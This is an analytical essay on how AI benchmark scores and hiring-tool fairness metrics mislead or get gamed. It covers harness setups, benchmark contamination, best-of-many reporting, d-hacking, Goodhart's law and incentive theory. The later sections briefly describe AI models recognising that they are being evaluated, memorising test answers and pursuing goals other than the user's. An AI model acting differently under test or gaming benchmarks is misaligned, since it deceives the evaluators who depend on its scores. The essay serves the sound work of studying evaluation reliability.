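ARC-AGI-3 gives a model unfamiliar games without telling it the rules or the aim. The model has to explore, work out both, and then win in as few moves as it can. How well it does depends very heavily on whether it remembers its earlier reasoning.

ARC Prize uses two setups. In the standard one, every company's model gets the same simple interface and has to write down any information it will need later. The other, called the provider adapter, uses features that the model's developer built. For OpenAI's models, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

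*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% with an adapter. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% on the standard setup and 97.5% with an adapter. The order of the leading models also changed between setups, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on the standard setup at 81.2%.

ARC Prize's published results table lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46%, without labeling the setup. The Gemini figure matches its adapter score, so the table apparently shows each model's best result. A buyer using only this table would rank GPT-6.2 ahead of Fable and see almost no difference between Fable and Gemini, although Fable is well ahead of both on the standard setup.

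Chance might explain part of Fable's lead. According to an ARC Prize post from the spring or summer, the non-public test had 55 games. If those games are a random sample of possible ones, a score of 70% has a margin of error of up to about 12 percentage points. The margin of error on the difference between two models is probably smaller than this suggests, because they play the same games. Chance is much less likely to explain the 30-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores.

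ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* has more detail on an earlier version of the model. ARC Prize varied how much reasoning the model could do before each move.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

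The effort setting hardly affected the score with the adapter, but changed it by up to 45 points on the standard setup, where the model did worse with a little reasoning than with none. The adapter's higher score didn't come from spending more, since its runs were cheaper.

The disagreement between OpenAI and ARC Prize over setups began with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% on the official test. In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history had tripled the result. The Decoder explained that the official setup had been discarding Sol's reasoning after every action. With the new settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official setup. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures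 a model together with the software around it. ARC Prize replied that settings specific to one provider would make comparisons unfair.

Both positions are reasonable because the two scores serve different purposes. Someone who wants to compare models under equal conditions needs the standard setup. A company that plans to use OpenAI's product with its memory features switched on will learn more from the adapter score. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and says it will label each one, which is better than publishing only one. The equivalent for the CV-screening vendor would be to test the tool with the instructions, memory and model version that employers will use.

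Published scores can change after the test. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found five altered figures. The score for a competitor, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. A contract that cites a score should record the date and the exact conditions.

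### Equal on the index, 17 points apart at work

Combining many benchmarks reduces the effect of a flaw in any one of them. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index does this, and Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 on it. But Epoch also gave six models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand, and on these tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Hong reports that no model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

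Epoch's staff complained that the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the most important findings. Benchmarks with fixed answers rarely test for these weaknesses. But Epoch's staff were judging the models on their own organisation's tasks and by their own standards, so another company might rank the models differently.

GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology, which the firm made with 14 specialist partners. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first, although the model was bad at software engineering. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect the most advanced models to be most valuable and left out others, such as government and real estate. That is a reasonable choice for tracking the most advanced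 models, but the ranking may not apply to a local council's work.

An average can hide this sort of variation. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* showed that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. The overall order might have been different if the index had included more programming tests and fewer mathematics ones. An employer buying a programming assistant should care more about the software engineering scores.

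### Reviews of benchmark validity

A benchmark can give the same score every time and still measure the wrong thing, so researchers have also begun to check large numbers of benchmarks for validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. It argues that weak links between a benchmark's tasks and the ability it is meant to measure can lead to poorly supported science and misguided policy, and it offers a checklist for designing new benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks for convergent and discriminant validity.

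*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains how to apply those two ideas to a group of benchmarks. MATH, FrontierMath, AIME 2024 and MathBench are all meant to test mathematical reasoning, so models that do well on one should generally do well on the others. Scores on these benchmarks should also correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities than with each other. If FrontierMath scores predicted reading scores as well as they predicted MATH scores, both mathematics tests might mostly be measuring general ability or model size.

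The simplest mathematical version, a latent factor model, treats each benchmark score as a hidden ability multiplied by how strongly that benchmark depends on it, plus an error specific to the benchmark. Researchers estimate the hidden ability from what several benchmarks' scores have in common. This reduces the effect of one test's odd wording or faulty answer key, but it can't remove an error that all the tests share. If every mathematics benchmark used the same AI grader, and that grader gave long answers higher scores, the estimate of mathematical ability would partly reflect answer length.

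Two measures of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as people intend, can give very different results. On GDPx's alignment tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6%, four times the previous best of 9.3%. SemiAnalysis attributed much of the gain to healthcare and insurance tasks in which the model asked permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. Mowshowitz, who quotes those figures, found the same model "pretty misaligned" because it often pursued something other than what the user wanted. His judgement is informal, but asking permission and understanding a request are different skills, and a single alignment score can easily miss one of them.

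### Comparing the metrics

No metric holds up against every kind of change, so the sensible choice depends on which changes are likely.

| Metric | Relatively robust to | Sensitive to |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | Mistakes in the records of who was suitable | Small samples, the cut-off, the choice of groups and the mix of applicants |
| Significance test on selection rates | False alarms in small samples | Sample size, since it misses big gaps in small samples and flags tiny ones in large samples |
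| False negative and false positive rates | Changes in the share of suitable applicants | The cut-off and mistakes in the records of who was suitable |
| Positive predictive value | Changes in the number of applicants, if the mix stays the same | The share of suitable applicants and the cut-off |
| Difference in average scores | The cut-off | The mix of applicants and small samples |
| Single benchmark score | A change of tester, if the setup is identical | Wording, answer keys, graders and the setup |
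| Index of several benchmarks | A flaw in any one benchmark | Which benchmarks it includes and how it weights them |
| Hand-graded work tasks | Quirks of AI graders | The choice of tasks and the graders' standards |

The easiest remedy is to report an interval with every ratio or score, but a standard that requires intervals also needs a rule for using them to pass or fail a tool. If the whole interval must be above 0.8, a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women would fail despite equal results, because its interval is 0.76 to 1.32. At the same rates, it would need about 155 applicants of each sex to pass, which puts small employers at a disadvantage. If a tool instead fails only when the whole interval is below 0.8, applicants to small employers have less protection. An employer that advanced 50 of 100 men could advance as few as 28 of 100 women and still pass. One compromise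 is to let small employers collect results over a longer period before their tools are judged.

Reporting several metrics helps when they have different weaknesses. A buyer can learn much more from an impact ratio, a significance test and ratios at a few cut-offs together than from any one of them, and an auditor can calculate them all from the same records. The report should also cover combined groups, such as Black women, if the employer has the demographic data. The auditor should choose the groups in advance, give the number of people in each, and correct for the number of comparisons.

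Benchmark testers can fix and publish their setup, including the instructions, model version, reasoning effort, memory settings and grader. A fixed setup makes scores comparable but may not match how people use the system, so a standard could require a second test under the conditions of actual use. If the two results differ as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's did, the buyer should ask which setup it is paying for.

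## How a fixed test is gamed

A metric that holds up despite small samples and odd wording can still fail once people make it a target. Economists and social scientists noticed this long before anyone benchmarked AI. Around 1970, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, estimated how the amount of money people held depended on incomes and interest rates. The Bank used his work as one argument for giving up direct controls on lending, and the relationship he had estimated broke down within a couple of years. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, a 1975 paper, Goodhart (1984) wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

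The psychologist Donald Campbell stated a similar law about public statistics. The more officials rely on a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more the number distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. In a school programme in Texarkana, for example, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to particular questions. As a result, the scores stopped measuring education and the teaching got worse.

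### Four ways a metric comes apart from its goal

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, which often occur together. The simplest, called regressional, arises when a metric equals the goal plus random error, so that a high score reflects luck as well as quality. Suppose twenty vendors enter CV-screening tools in a benchmark and an employer buys the winner. If quality and error vary equally among the tools, about half of the winner's lead over the average tool is luck. No vendor did anything wrong, and a better benchmark could reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

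In the extremal variant, the metric tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. For example, among ordinary hiring tools, those that agree more often with recruiters may also choose better people. But a vendor that raises agreement from 90% to 99% may mostly be training its tool to copy the recruiters' prejudices.

The causal variant arises when someone changes something that accompanies the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so an automatic grader may learn to reward length, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. A documentation standard could fail in the same way. Careful companies may keep long lists of risks and also have few accidents. If a standard requires long lists, careless companies will write them and have as many accidents as before.

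The fourth variant, adversarial, involves someone whose aims differ from those of the person who chose the metric. For example, a vendor that knows which applications an auditor will use could train its tool to treat those particular applicants evenly.

Aiming at a metric can be useless or harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law, and proves that which form applies depends on how often the metric and the goal differ by a very large amount. If a few systems can score far higher than they deserve, perhaps because they have memorised the answers, a search for the highest score will tend to find them.

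### Reporting the best of many runs

Suppose a developer has ten equally good versions of a model, and chance moves each version's benchmark score up or down with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the developer publishes only the best score, that score will overstate the model's true level by about 3 points on average.

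| Versions tested | Expected overstatement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 27 | 4.0 points |
| 50 | 4.5 points |

If the versions really differ, part of the gain is real. Suppose their true quality also has a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of ten scores will then be about 4.4 points above the average version's true level, with half of that gap due to quality and half to luck. Choosing the best version is good engineering, but publishing the score that decided the choice is a mistake. The developer can avoid it by testing the chosen version again on new questions, if it can run a second test.

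In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this practice on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns these votes into scores that predict how often each model would beat another. On Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

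The researchers combined records of about two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find models being tested, they also sampled about 5,800 contests on the site in early 2025. In March alone, shortly before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions there. Google had ten between January and March, and academic laboratories had none. A provider could see its private versions' scores without ever publishing them.

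The study is less clear about how much this helped. In a simulation, the main text reports that the best of 20 versions scored about 50 points above a single entry, but the summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points with only ten versions. Singh and colleagues also ran a real test by entering two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. They scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable, but a company that published only the higher score would still gain four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

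LMArena, the site's operator, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the 100-point figure came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the spread of scores. It estimated that the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and would shrink to zero as new votes arrived. It also said that its policy, published in March 2024, let any provider test as many versions as the site had room for, and that larger laboratories submitted more because they developed more models.

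LMArena was right about the simulation, and its 11 points fit the arithmetic above if the random error in each score has a standard deviation of about 5 points. But that figure covers only the gain from luck, and a company with 27 different versions can also find the one whose style voters like best, which raises its score on Arena without necessarily making it more useful elsewhere. Both sides had a stake in the argument, since several of the researchers, including Singh, worked for Cohere, which enters its own models, and LMArena needs people to trust its ranking.

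Llama 4's leaderboard score did not measure the released product, because Meta had entered a different version from the one it released for download. The leaderboard's operator said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was customised to suit human preferences (quoted in Willison, 2025). The operator then added the released version as a separate entry.

LMArena has since changed its rules, though not in the way Singh and colleagues most wanted. In May 2025, LMArena (2025) began marking a model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release, if the provider had tested more than ten versions in parallel. By April 2026, the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) treated every anonymously tested model as preliminary until it had enough new votes. A provider that puts a model on the site just before launch must also confirm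 in writing that it will release the same model. These changes are useful because new votes can't have influenced the choice of version.

Providers can still test several versions of a model and keep the results private under *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of Arena's policy. Arena has also become vaguer about how much data it will release. In 2025 it promised to publish all the votes behind the public ranking, but the 2026 policy refers to sharing portions of the data.

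Singh and colleagues had proposed publishing every score, including those of private versions, and limiting each provider to about three versions at a time. With every score public, readers could allow for the number of attempts, but companies would reveal unfinished products, and some might stop testing early versions where outsiders can find faults. In the example in the table, a limit of three instead of 27 would cut the overstatement from 4.0 points to 1.7, but it would also restrict a company that has good reasons to compare many designs. Neither rule would cover tests that a company runs itself, so a developer with a copy of the questions could still try a hundred versions and report only one.

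### Training on the test

A model may also have seen the questions, or even the answers, during training. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen by accident because developers train models on huge amounts of internet text.

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. Each of its 500 tasks came from a real problem in one of 12 public software projects. The model received a description of the problem and the unrepaired code, and hidden tests checked whether its repair worked. OpenAI published this version of SWE-bench in August 2024, after experienced engineers had screened the tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and urged other developers to do the same, for reasons given in its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

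One reason was contamination. OpenAI used its model GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had learned of the setting from a later version of the software.

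GPT-5 had the answers while it asked the questions in this experiment, so it could have revealed them, although a second model checked the worst cases for this. OpenAI also didn't report how many tasks each model remembered, so nobody can correct the published scores for this effect.

The other reason was faulty marking. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Those tasks make up 16% of the whole benchmark. Many of the hidden tests rejected correct repairs for lacking a detail that the description had left out. A model without inside knowledge would therefore struggle to score above 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Near that limit, remembering the original repair is one of the few ways a model can score higher.

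The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI might have a competitive motive, since contamination can raise rival models' scores. The evidence against the benchmark is still strong, and some of it comes from OpenAI's own model.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported an audit in which a review assisted by AI agents judged 200 of the tasks broken and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Even by the lower count, only 531 tasks were sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of those passes may not be the result of gaming, because certain tests were too weak to detect an incomplete repair.

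Keeping the questions secret is one defence against contamination. MLCommons, the industry consortium, publishes about half of the prompts in its AILuminate safety benchmark for practice and uses the hidden half for official grades. ARC Prize also tests models on games that it doesn't publish. But outsiders can't check hidden questions for mistakes. OpenAI's auditors found the faults in SWE-bench because they could read the tasks, the tests and the original fixes. Testing can also expose the questions, because a company that runs a model on its own servers receives them during the test.

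Replacing the questions regularly limits the damage from a leak, but new questions cost money. They may also be harder or easier than the old ones, which makes scores from different years hard to compare. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write in private and trained reviewers grade, an approach it calls "resource-intensive".

New questions also give little protection if they closely resemble old ones. Arena's visitors supply new requests every day, but providers learn what those requests are like. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%. In an experiment with a fixed amount of training, they found that raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on Arena requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little improvement on other tasks. A model can therefore get much better at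 a familiar kind of question without becoming much better in general. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much in the live ranking.

A hidden test would be harder to build for hiring software. Somebody would have to collect thousands of CVs that no vendor had seen, with reliable information about which candidates were suitable, and replace them as vendors learned what they were like. A set of nurses' CVs would be little use for testing a tool that screens accountants.

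### Choosing the version that looks fairest

Chance can make a tool look fairer than it is, just as it can inflate a benchmark score. Suppose a vendor has ten versions of its CV-screening tool, and each would advance women at 0.8 times the men's rate in the long run. The vendor tests each version on a different sample of 100 men and 100 women. The version that looks best for women will typically have a ratio of about 1.02, and the vendor could present it as free of disparity. If the vendor tested all ten on the same applicants, their results would tend to be correlated and the effect would be smaller.

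Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, call this discrimination-hacking, by analogy with p-hacking, in which a researcher tries one analysis after another until a result looks statistically significant. They demonstrated it on Boston mortgage data. They trained four common kinds of model to reduce the difference between men's and women's selection rates, on each of ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets. The second column of figures below comes from the division in which logistic regression looked fairest.

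| Model | Average difference over ten divisions | Difference in one chosen division |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6% | 12.8% |
| Logistic regression | 20.1% | 6.7% |
| Random forest | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| Support vector machine | 9.0% | 8.4% |

Logistic regression was by far the least fair model on average but the fairest in the chosen division. Its accuracy was about 92% in both columns, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the problem. On a German credit dataset, logistic regression again had the largest average difference, at 9.2%, but a difference of only 0.8% in one division. This example is less striking because the four models' averages were close, between 8.1% and 9.2%.

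A company can also choose to run the test in a place where its model looks better. In another experiment, Black and colleagues trained models on data from one part of Boston, then tested them there and in another part. The difference for logistic regression was 8.7% in the first area and 30.6% in the second.

Vendors still have good reason to compare versions. Black, Koepke and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that companies should have a duty to search for less discriminatory models in fields such as employment and credit, because equally accurate models can affect groups very differently. A vendor that takes this duty seriously will try many versions, and unless it checks the best-scoring one on fresh data, it may sincerely believe a figure that is mostly due to luck.

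*D-Hacking* recommends that developers record every analysis, commit in advance to the fairness tests they will run, and repeat the tests over several divisions of the data. Developers can also set some applicants aside, choose the version of the tool without them, and use them only for the final check. For small employers, this would make the final check less precise. In the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women, holding back half of them for the final check would widen the confidence interval from 0.59–1.09 to 0.52–1.24. The reserved data are also no longer useful for a final check once the vendor has seen the result and adjusted the tool.

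### Software that recognises a test

Honest developers can get misleading scores in all of these ways. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the standard example of deliberate cheating. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected laboratory tests from a car's steering, speed, running time and air pressure. The software ran the pollution controls in full only during a test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had such software, and it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

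Fines and prosecutions can deter that kind of fraud, but they can't remove the effect of luck from a best-of-ten score. Intent is also hard to prove when the same behaviour has an innocent explanation. A vendor accused of d-hacking can say that it was looking for a fairer model, and a developer whose model has memorised a benchmark can say that the questions were in text collected from the internet. Rules about conduct can be enforced without proving intent. A standard could require a vendor to log every version it tests and disclose what it did to keep test questions out of the training data, and an assessor could check both.

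Such rules would not have exposed Volkswagen, whose cars did pass in the laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The European Union began to require road tests for new models in 2017. A test that resembles normal driving is much harder for a car to recognise, but the results are less repeatable because weather, traffic and drivers vary. The EU at first allowed new models to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, partly to give manufacturers time to adapt.

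An AI system may also be able to recognise a test. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes, reported that the model showed more signs of recognising that it was under evaluation. Even simple hiring software could detect hundreds of almost identical CVs arriving in one afternoon. The nearest equivalent of a road test is to examine the tool's decisions about real applicants, or to mix invented applications in with real ones. To examine real decisions, the auditor needs the employer's records and personal data about applicants. Invented applications take up recruiters' time, and the CVs have to be varied and realistic enough to pass for real ones.

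## How precise a standard should be

One response to gaming is to write requirements less precisely, so that a vendor has no fixed number to aim at. A law could require hiring tools to be fair and let a court decide, after a complaint, whether a particular tool was fair. Lawyers have long argued about when this works better than a detailed rule, and economists have studied the closely related problem of how to reward people when the available measure of their work is poor.

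### Rules and general duties

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes two kinds of law by when someone works out what they require. Lawmakers set a rule, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h, before anyone acts, whereas a court decides afterwards what a duty to drive at a reasonable speed required. Lawyers call the second kind a "standard", but an engineer's standard supplies the detail that a lawyer's leaves out, so "general duty" is a clearer name.

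A precise rule costs more to write than a general duty but less to apply. Suppose a committee must spend €500,000 studying hiring tools before it can set an acceptable error rate, and each vendor then spends €2,000 checking its tool. Under a general duty, the committee spends nothing, but each vendor spends €20,000 on advice about what a court would probably accept. The rule saves each vendor €18,000, so it is cheaper overall once there are at least 28 vendors. If only three companies sell a type of system, the general duty is much cheaper.

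Compliance may differ too. Some vendors would skip the €20,000 advice and guess. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow a rule they can look up than a duty defined only after they have acted.

However, a rule fits badly in cases its drafters didn't foresee. An error limit based on office jobs might be far too lax for airline pilots and make no sense for a chatbot that interviews applicants. But a bad fit can have more than one cause. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates how finely a law distinguishes between cases from when lawmakers or courts supply the detail. One error limit for all jobs is a rule, and so is a list of 40 limits for 40 occupations, which would fit better but take more work to write and use. A court that decides afterwards can also apply a crude test or a subtle one. People who complain that a rule is too rigid may therefore only need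 a more detailed rule. More detail can't help with the chatbot, though, if nobody had thought of it when the committee wrote the rule.

The AI Act combines the two approaches by setting general duties in the law and leaving the detail to harmonised standards. Until a standard on accuracy is published, a vendor that wants to prepare has to pay for advice or guess.

### Rewarding a score that misses part of the goal

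Kaplow's comparison of costs leaves out how a precise test changes what companies work on. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a debate over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills tested.

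A simple model shows how much such a reward can lose. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons 2001) uses two activities, but the model works for any number. A company decides how much effort to put into each activity, and the vector a lists these amounts. The vector f lists the effect of one unit of each activity on the goal, and g lists its effect on the score. The total effect on the goal is f·a, the sum of the products of matching entries, and the score is g·a. Effort costs the company ½|a|², half the sum of the squared amounts, so each extra unit of an activity costs more than the last. The company earns a reward of b per point of score. For a vendor, the reward might be extra sales or a lower risk of a fine.

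- The company maximises its reward minus its costs, b(g·a) − ½|a|², by choosing a = bg.
- The net benefit, which is the effect on the goal minus the cost of effort, is then b(f·g) − ½b²|g|².
- The best reward is b = (f·g) / |g|², which gives a net benefit of (f·g)² / 2|g|².
- If the score matched the goal exactly, g would equal f and the net benefit would be ½|f|².
- Dividing one by the other gives (f·g)² / (|f|²|g|²), which is cos²θ, where θ is the angle between f and g.

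So even the best possible reward based on a score achieves only a share of the attainable benefit, equal to the squared cosine of that angle. Budde (2006) derives this share in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* and credits the use of the cosine to the economist George Baker.

Suppose the vendor of a CV-screening tool can make hiring fairer in two equally valuable ways. It can drop requirements that the job doesn't need and that mostly exclude women, or adapt the tool for disabled applicants. An impact ratio for men and women reflects only the first, so f = (1, 1) and g = (1, 0). The angle is 45 degrees and the squared cosine is ½. The vendor does all the useful work on requirements and none on disability, so it achieves half the attainable benefit.

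Now suppose the vendor can raise the ratio just as easily by searching for a favorable sample of applicants, which helps nobody. Adding this third activity gives f = (1, 1, 0) and g = (1, 0, 1). The angle between them is 60 degrees, and the share falls to a quarter.

The best reward also falls, from 1 to ½. The table shows the net benefit at different rewards, when the most anyone could achieve is 1.

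| Reward per point | Vendor can't choose the sample | Vendor can choose the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.38 | −0.75 |

A reward of 1 is ideal for the ratio that the vendor can't game, but it has no net benefit for the one it can game, because the vendor spends as much on hunting for samples as on improving the tool. A reward of 1.5 is worse than having no test. Rewards should therefore be weaker for a metric that the vendor can game, though a regulator who sees disappointing results may be tempted to raise the fines.

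Adding a score for the neglected activity may not solve the problem. *Misaligned Agents* (2026), which applies the same theory to managers, finds that the best contracts put less weight on whatever is poorly measured, so managers spend too much on what is measured well. Raising the weight on the poorly measured part would only encourage more gaming there. The paper looks instead at whom the firm chooses as manager. An employer can similarly choose a vendor it has reason to trust, but a regulator has to deal with every vendor in the market.

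### Correlation, noise and the model's assumptions

Choosing the metric that correlates best with the goal can go wrong, as Gibbons explains, following Baker, because what matters is which actions the reward encourages. A company's earnings and its share price may rise and fall together because both depend on the state of the economy, but managers who are paid for earnings may still neglect long-term work that would raise the share price. So even a strong correlation between impact ratios and fair treatment among today's tools is a poor reason to tie contracts to the ratio.

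Noise still reduces the benefit of a standard. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by how far it distorts effort and how much risk it imposes. In Budde's version, the share of the attainable benefit achieved is the squared cosine multiplied by a second fraction, which shrinks as the score becomes noisier and as the person being judged becomes more averse to risk. Suppose a panel of experts reviews the whole hiring process, and its judgement matches the goal well enough for a squared cosine of 0.9. If its verdicts are so unpredictable that the second fraction is 0.5, the review achieves 45% of the attainable benefit, slightly less than the 50% from an exact ratio that ignores disability. If the experts are somewhat more consistent and the fraction is 0.6, the review achieves 54%, more than the ratio.

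These figures are illustrations, since nobody can measure f and g for a real hiring tool. The model also assumes that each unit of an activity adds the same amount to the goal and the score, that the reward rises in a straight line with the score, and that somebody sets the reward at the best level. A standards body can't set the reward, because the value of passing its test depends on buyers, courts and the size of fines.

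The model's assumption that work on one activity doesn't affect the cost of another is especially important. If work on either makes the other cheaper, a narrow score does less damage. In one case Budde gives, the share rises from a half to three-quarters. With Budde's costs, the same would happen in the first hiring example if checking the tool's requirements for women also uncovered some of the barriers to disabled applicants.

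A narrow score does more harm when measured and unmeasured activities compete for the same staff and time. Holmstrom and Milgrom examine an extreme case, a builder who renovates a home. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful and gives good advice. Time spent on one is taken from the other, and a job done without any care is worthless. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract then pays a fixed price, because any bonus for finishing on time would draw all the builder's attention to the deadline. The result holds even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

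This argument depends on the builder being willing to do some careful work without a bonus. A vendor that fears lawsuits or wants to protect its reputation may behave like that builder, in which case a high-stakes test could make things worse. If a vendor would otherwise do nothing, even a distorted test is probably better than none, provided little depends on it.

### Pass marks, published figures, procedures and presumptions

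A fixed pass mark works well when the hazard has a known danger point, such as the voltage at which insulation fails, and the measurement is hard to fake. It is easy to check and treats everyone alike, but the reward jumps suddenly at the threshold. Gibbons points out that a worker paid for reaching a target has no reason to do more. Under the four-fifths rule, a vendor whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.85 gains nothing by improving it, while a vendor at 0.79 gains a lot from a tiny change. Gibbons cites the food company H.J. Heinz, which paid division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers delivered steady growth by shifting shipment dates and paying for services in advance, at some cost to the company.

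If vendors have to publish the ratio but no pass mark applies, the jump disappears. An improvement from 0.85 to 0.9 might win a few customers, and a vendor at 0.3 looks worse than one at 0.79. Less also depends on any one result, as the model implies it should when a metric is distorted. But this design relies on readers who understand the number and can act on it. Rejected applicants can't switch to another vendor, and an employer may not care about the ratio. Buyers or their lawyers might also start treating 0.8 as the limit, which would bring back the pass mark without anyone having decided it was a good one.

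A required procedure is useful where results are hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that an employer can get more of an activity by rewarding it or by making the alternatives less attractive, and that employers rely on restrictions when they can't assess performance well. A salesperson on commission can be allowed to run personal errands in working hours, because losing commission is enough of a deterrent, but an official on a fixed salary needs rules about the use of office time.

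The most valuable procedures for AI tests are probably those that block a specific kind of gaming. If a standard makes the vendor test its tool on all of last year's applicants, the vendor can no longer pick a sample that makes the tool look good, and the share of the benefit in the example returns from a quarter to a half. An assessor can check this from the records. "Assess the risks to applicants" is a much weaker requirement, because a vendor can meet it without changing anything.

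The European Union imposes a general duty and gives vendors who follow the standard a presumption of conformity. Unlike a plain rule, this lets a vendor with an unusual product show that it meets the duty in some other way. But few vendors may want to pay for a separate legal argument, so the optional standard can become the only one anyone uses. If regulators seldom challenge the presumption, vendors also end up doing no more than the standard requires.

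In the model, the presumption is part of the reward for passing, so a vendor that passes a test covering little of the goal should get a presumption that is narrow or easy to rebut. A vendor that met a standard measuring only impact ratios by sex, for example, could still have to prove by other means that its tool was fair to disabled applicants. Vendors would then need the €20,000 advice again for whatever the presumption didn't cover. That expense seems justified where the test is easy to game and the harm is serious, but less so for a requirement such as keeping logs, which an assessor can check almost completely.

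These designs can be combined. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should group easily measured tasks into one job, with strong rewards, and put hard-to-measure tasks into another. A vendor could give its engineers targets for speed and accuracy and pay a separate team a fixed salary to investigate applicants' complaints. A single team with both duties and a bonus for accuracy would probably leave the complaints until last.

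### Whether vagueness protects the goal

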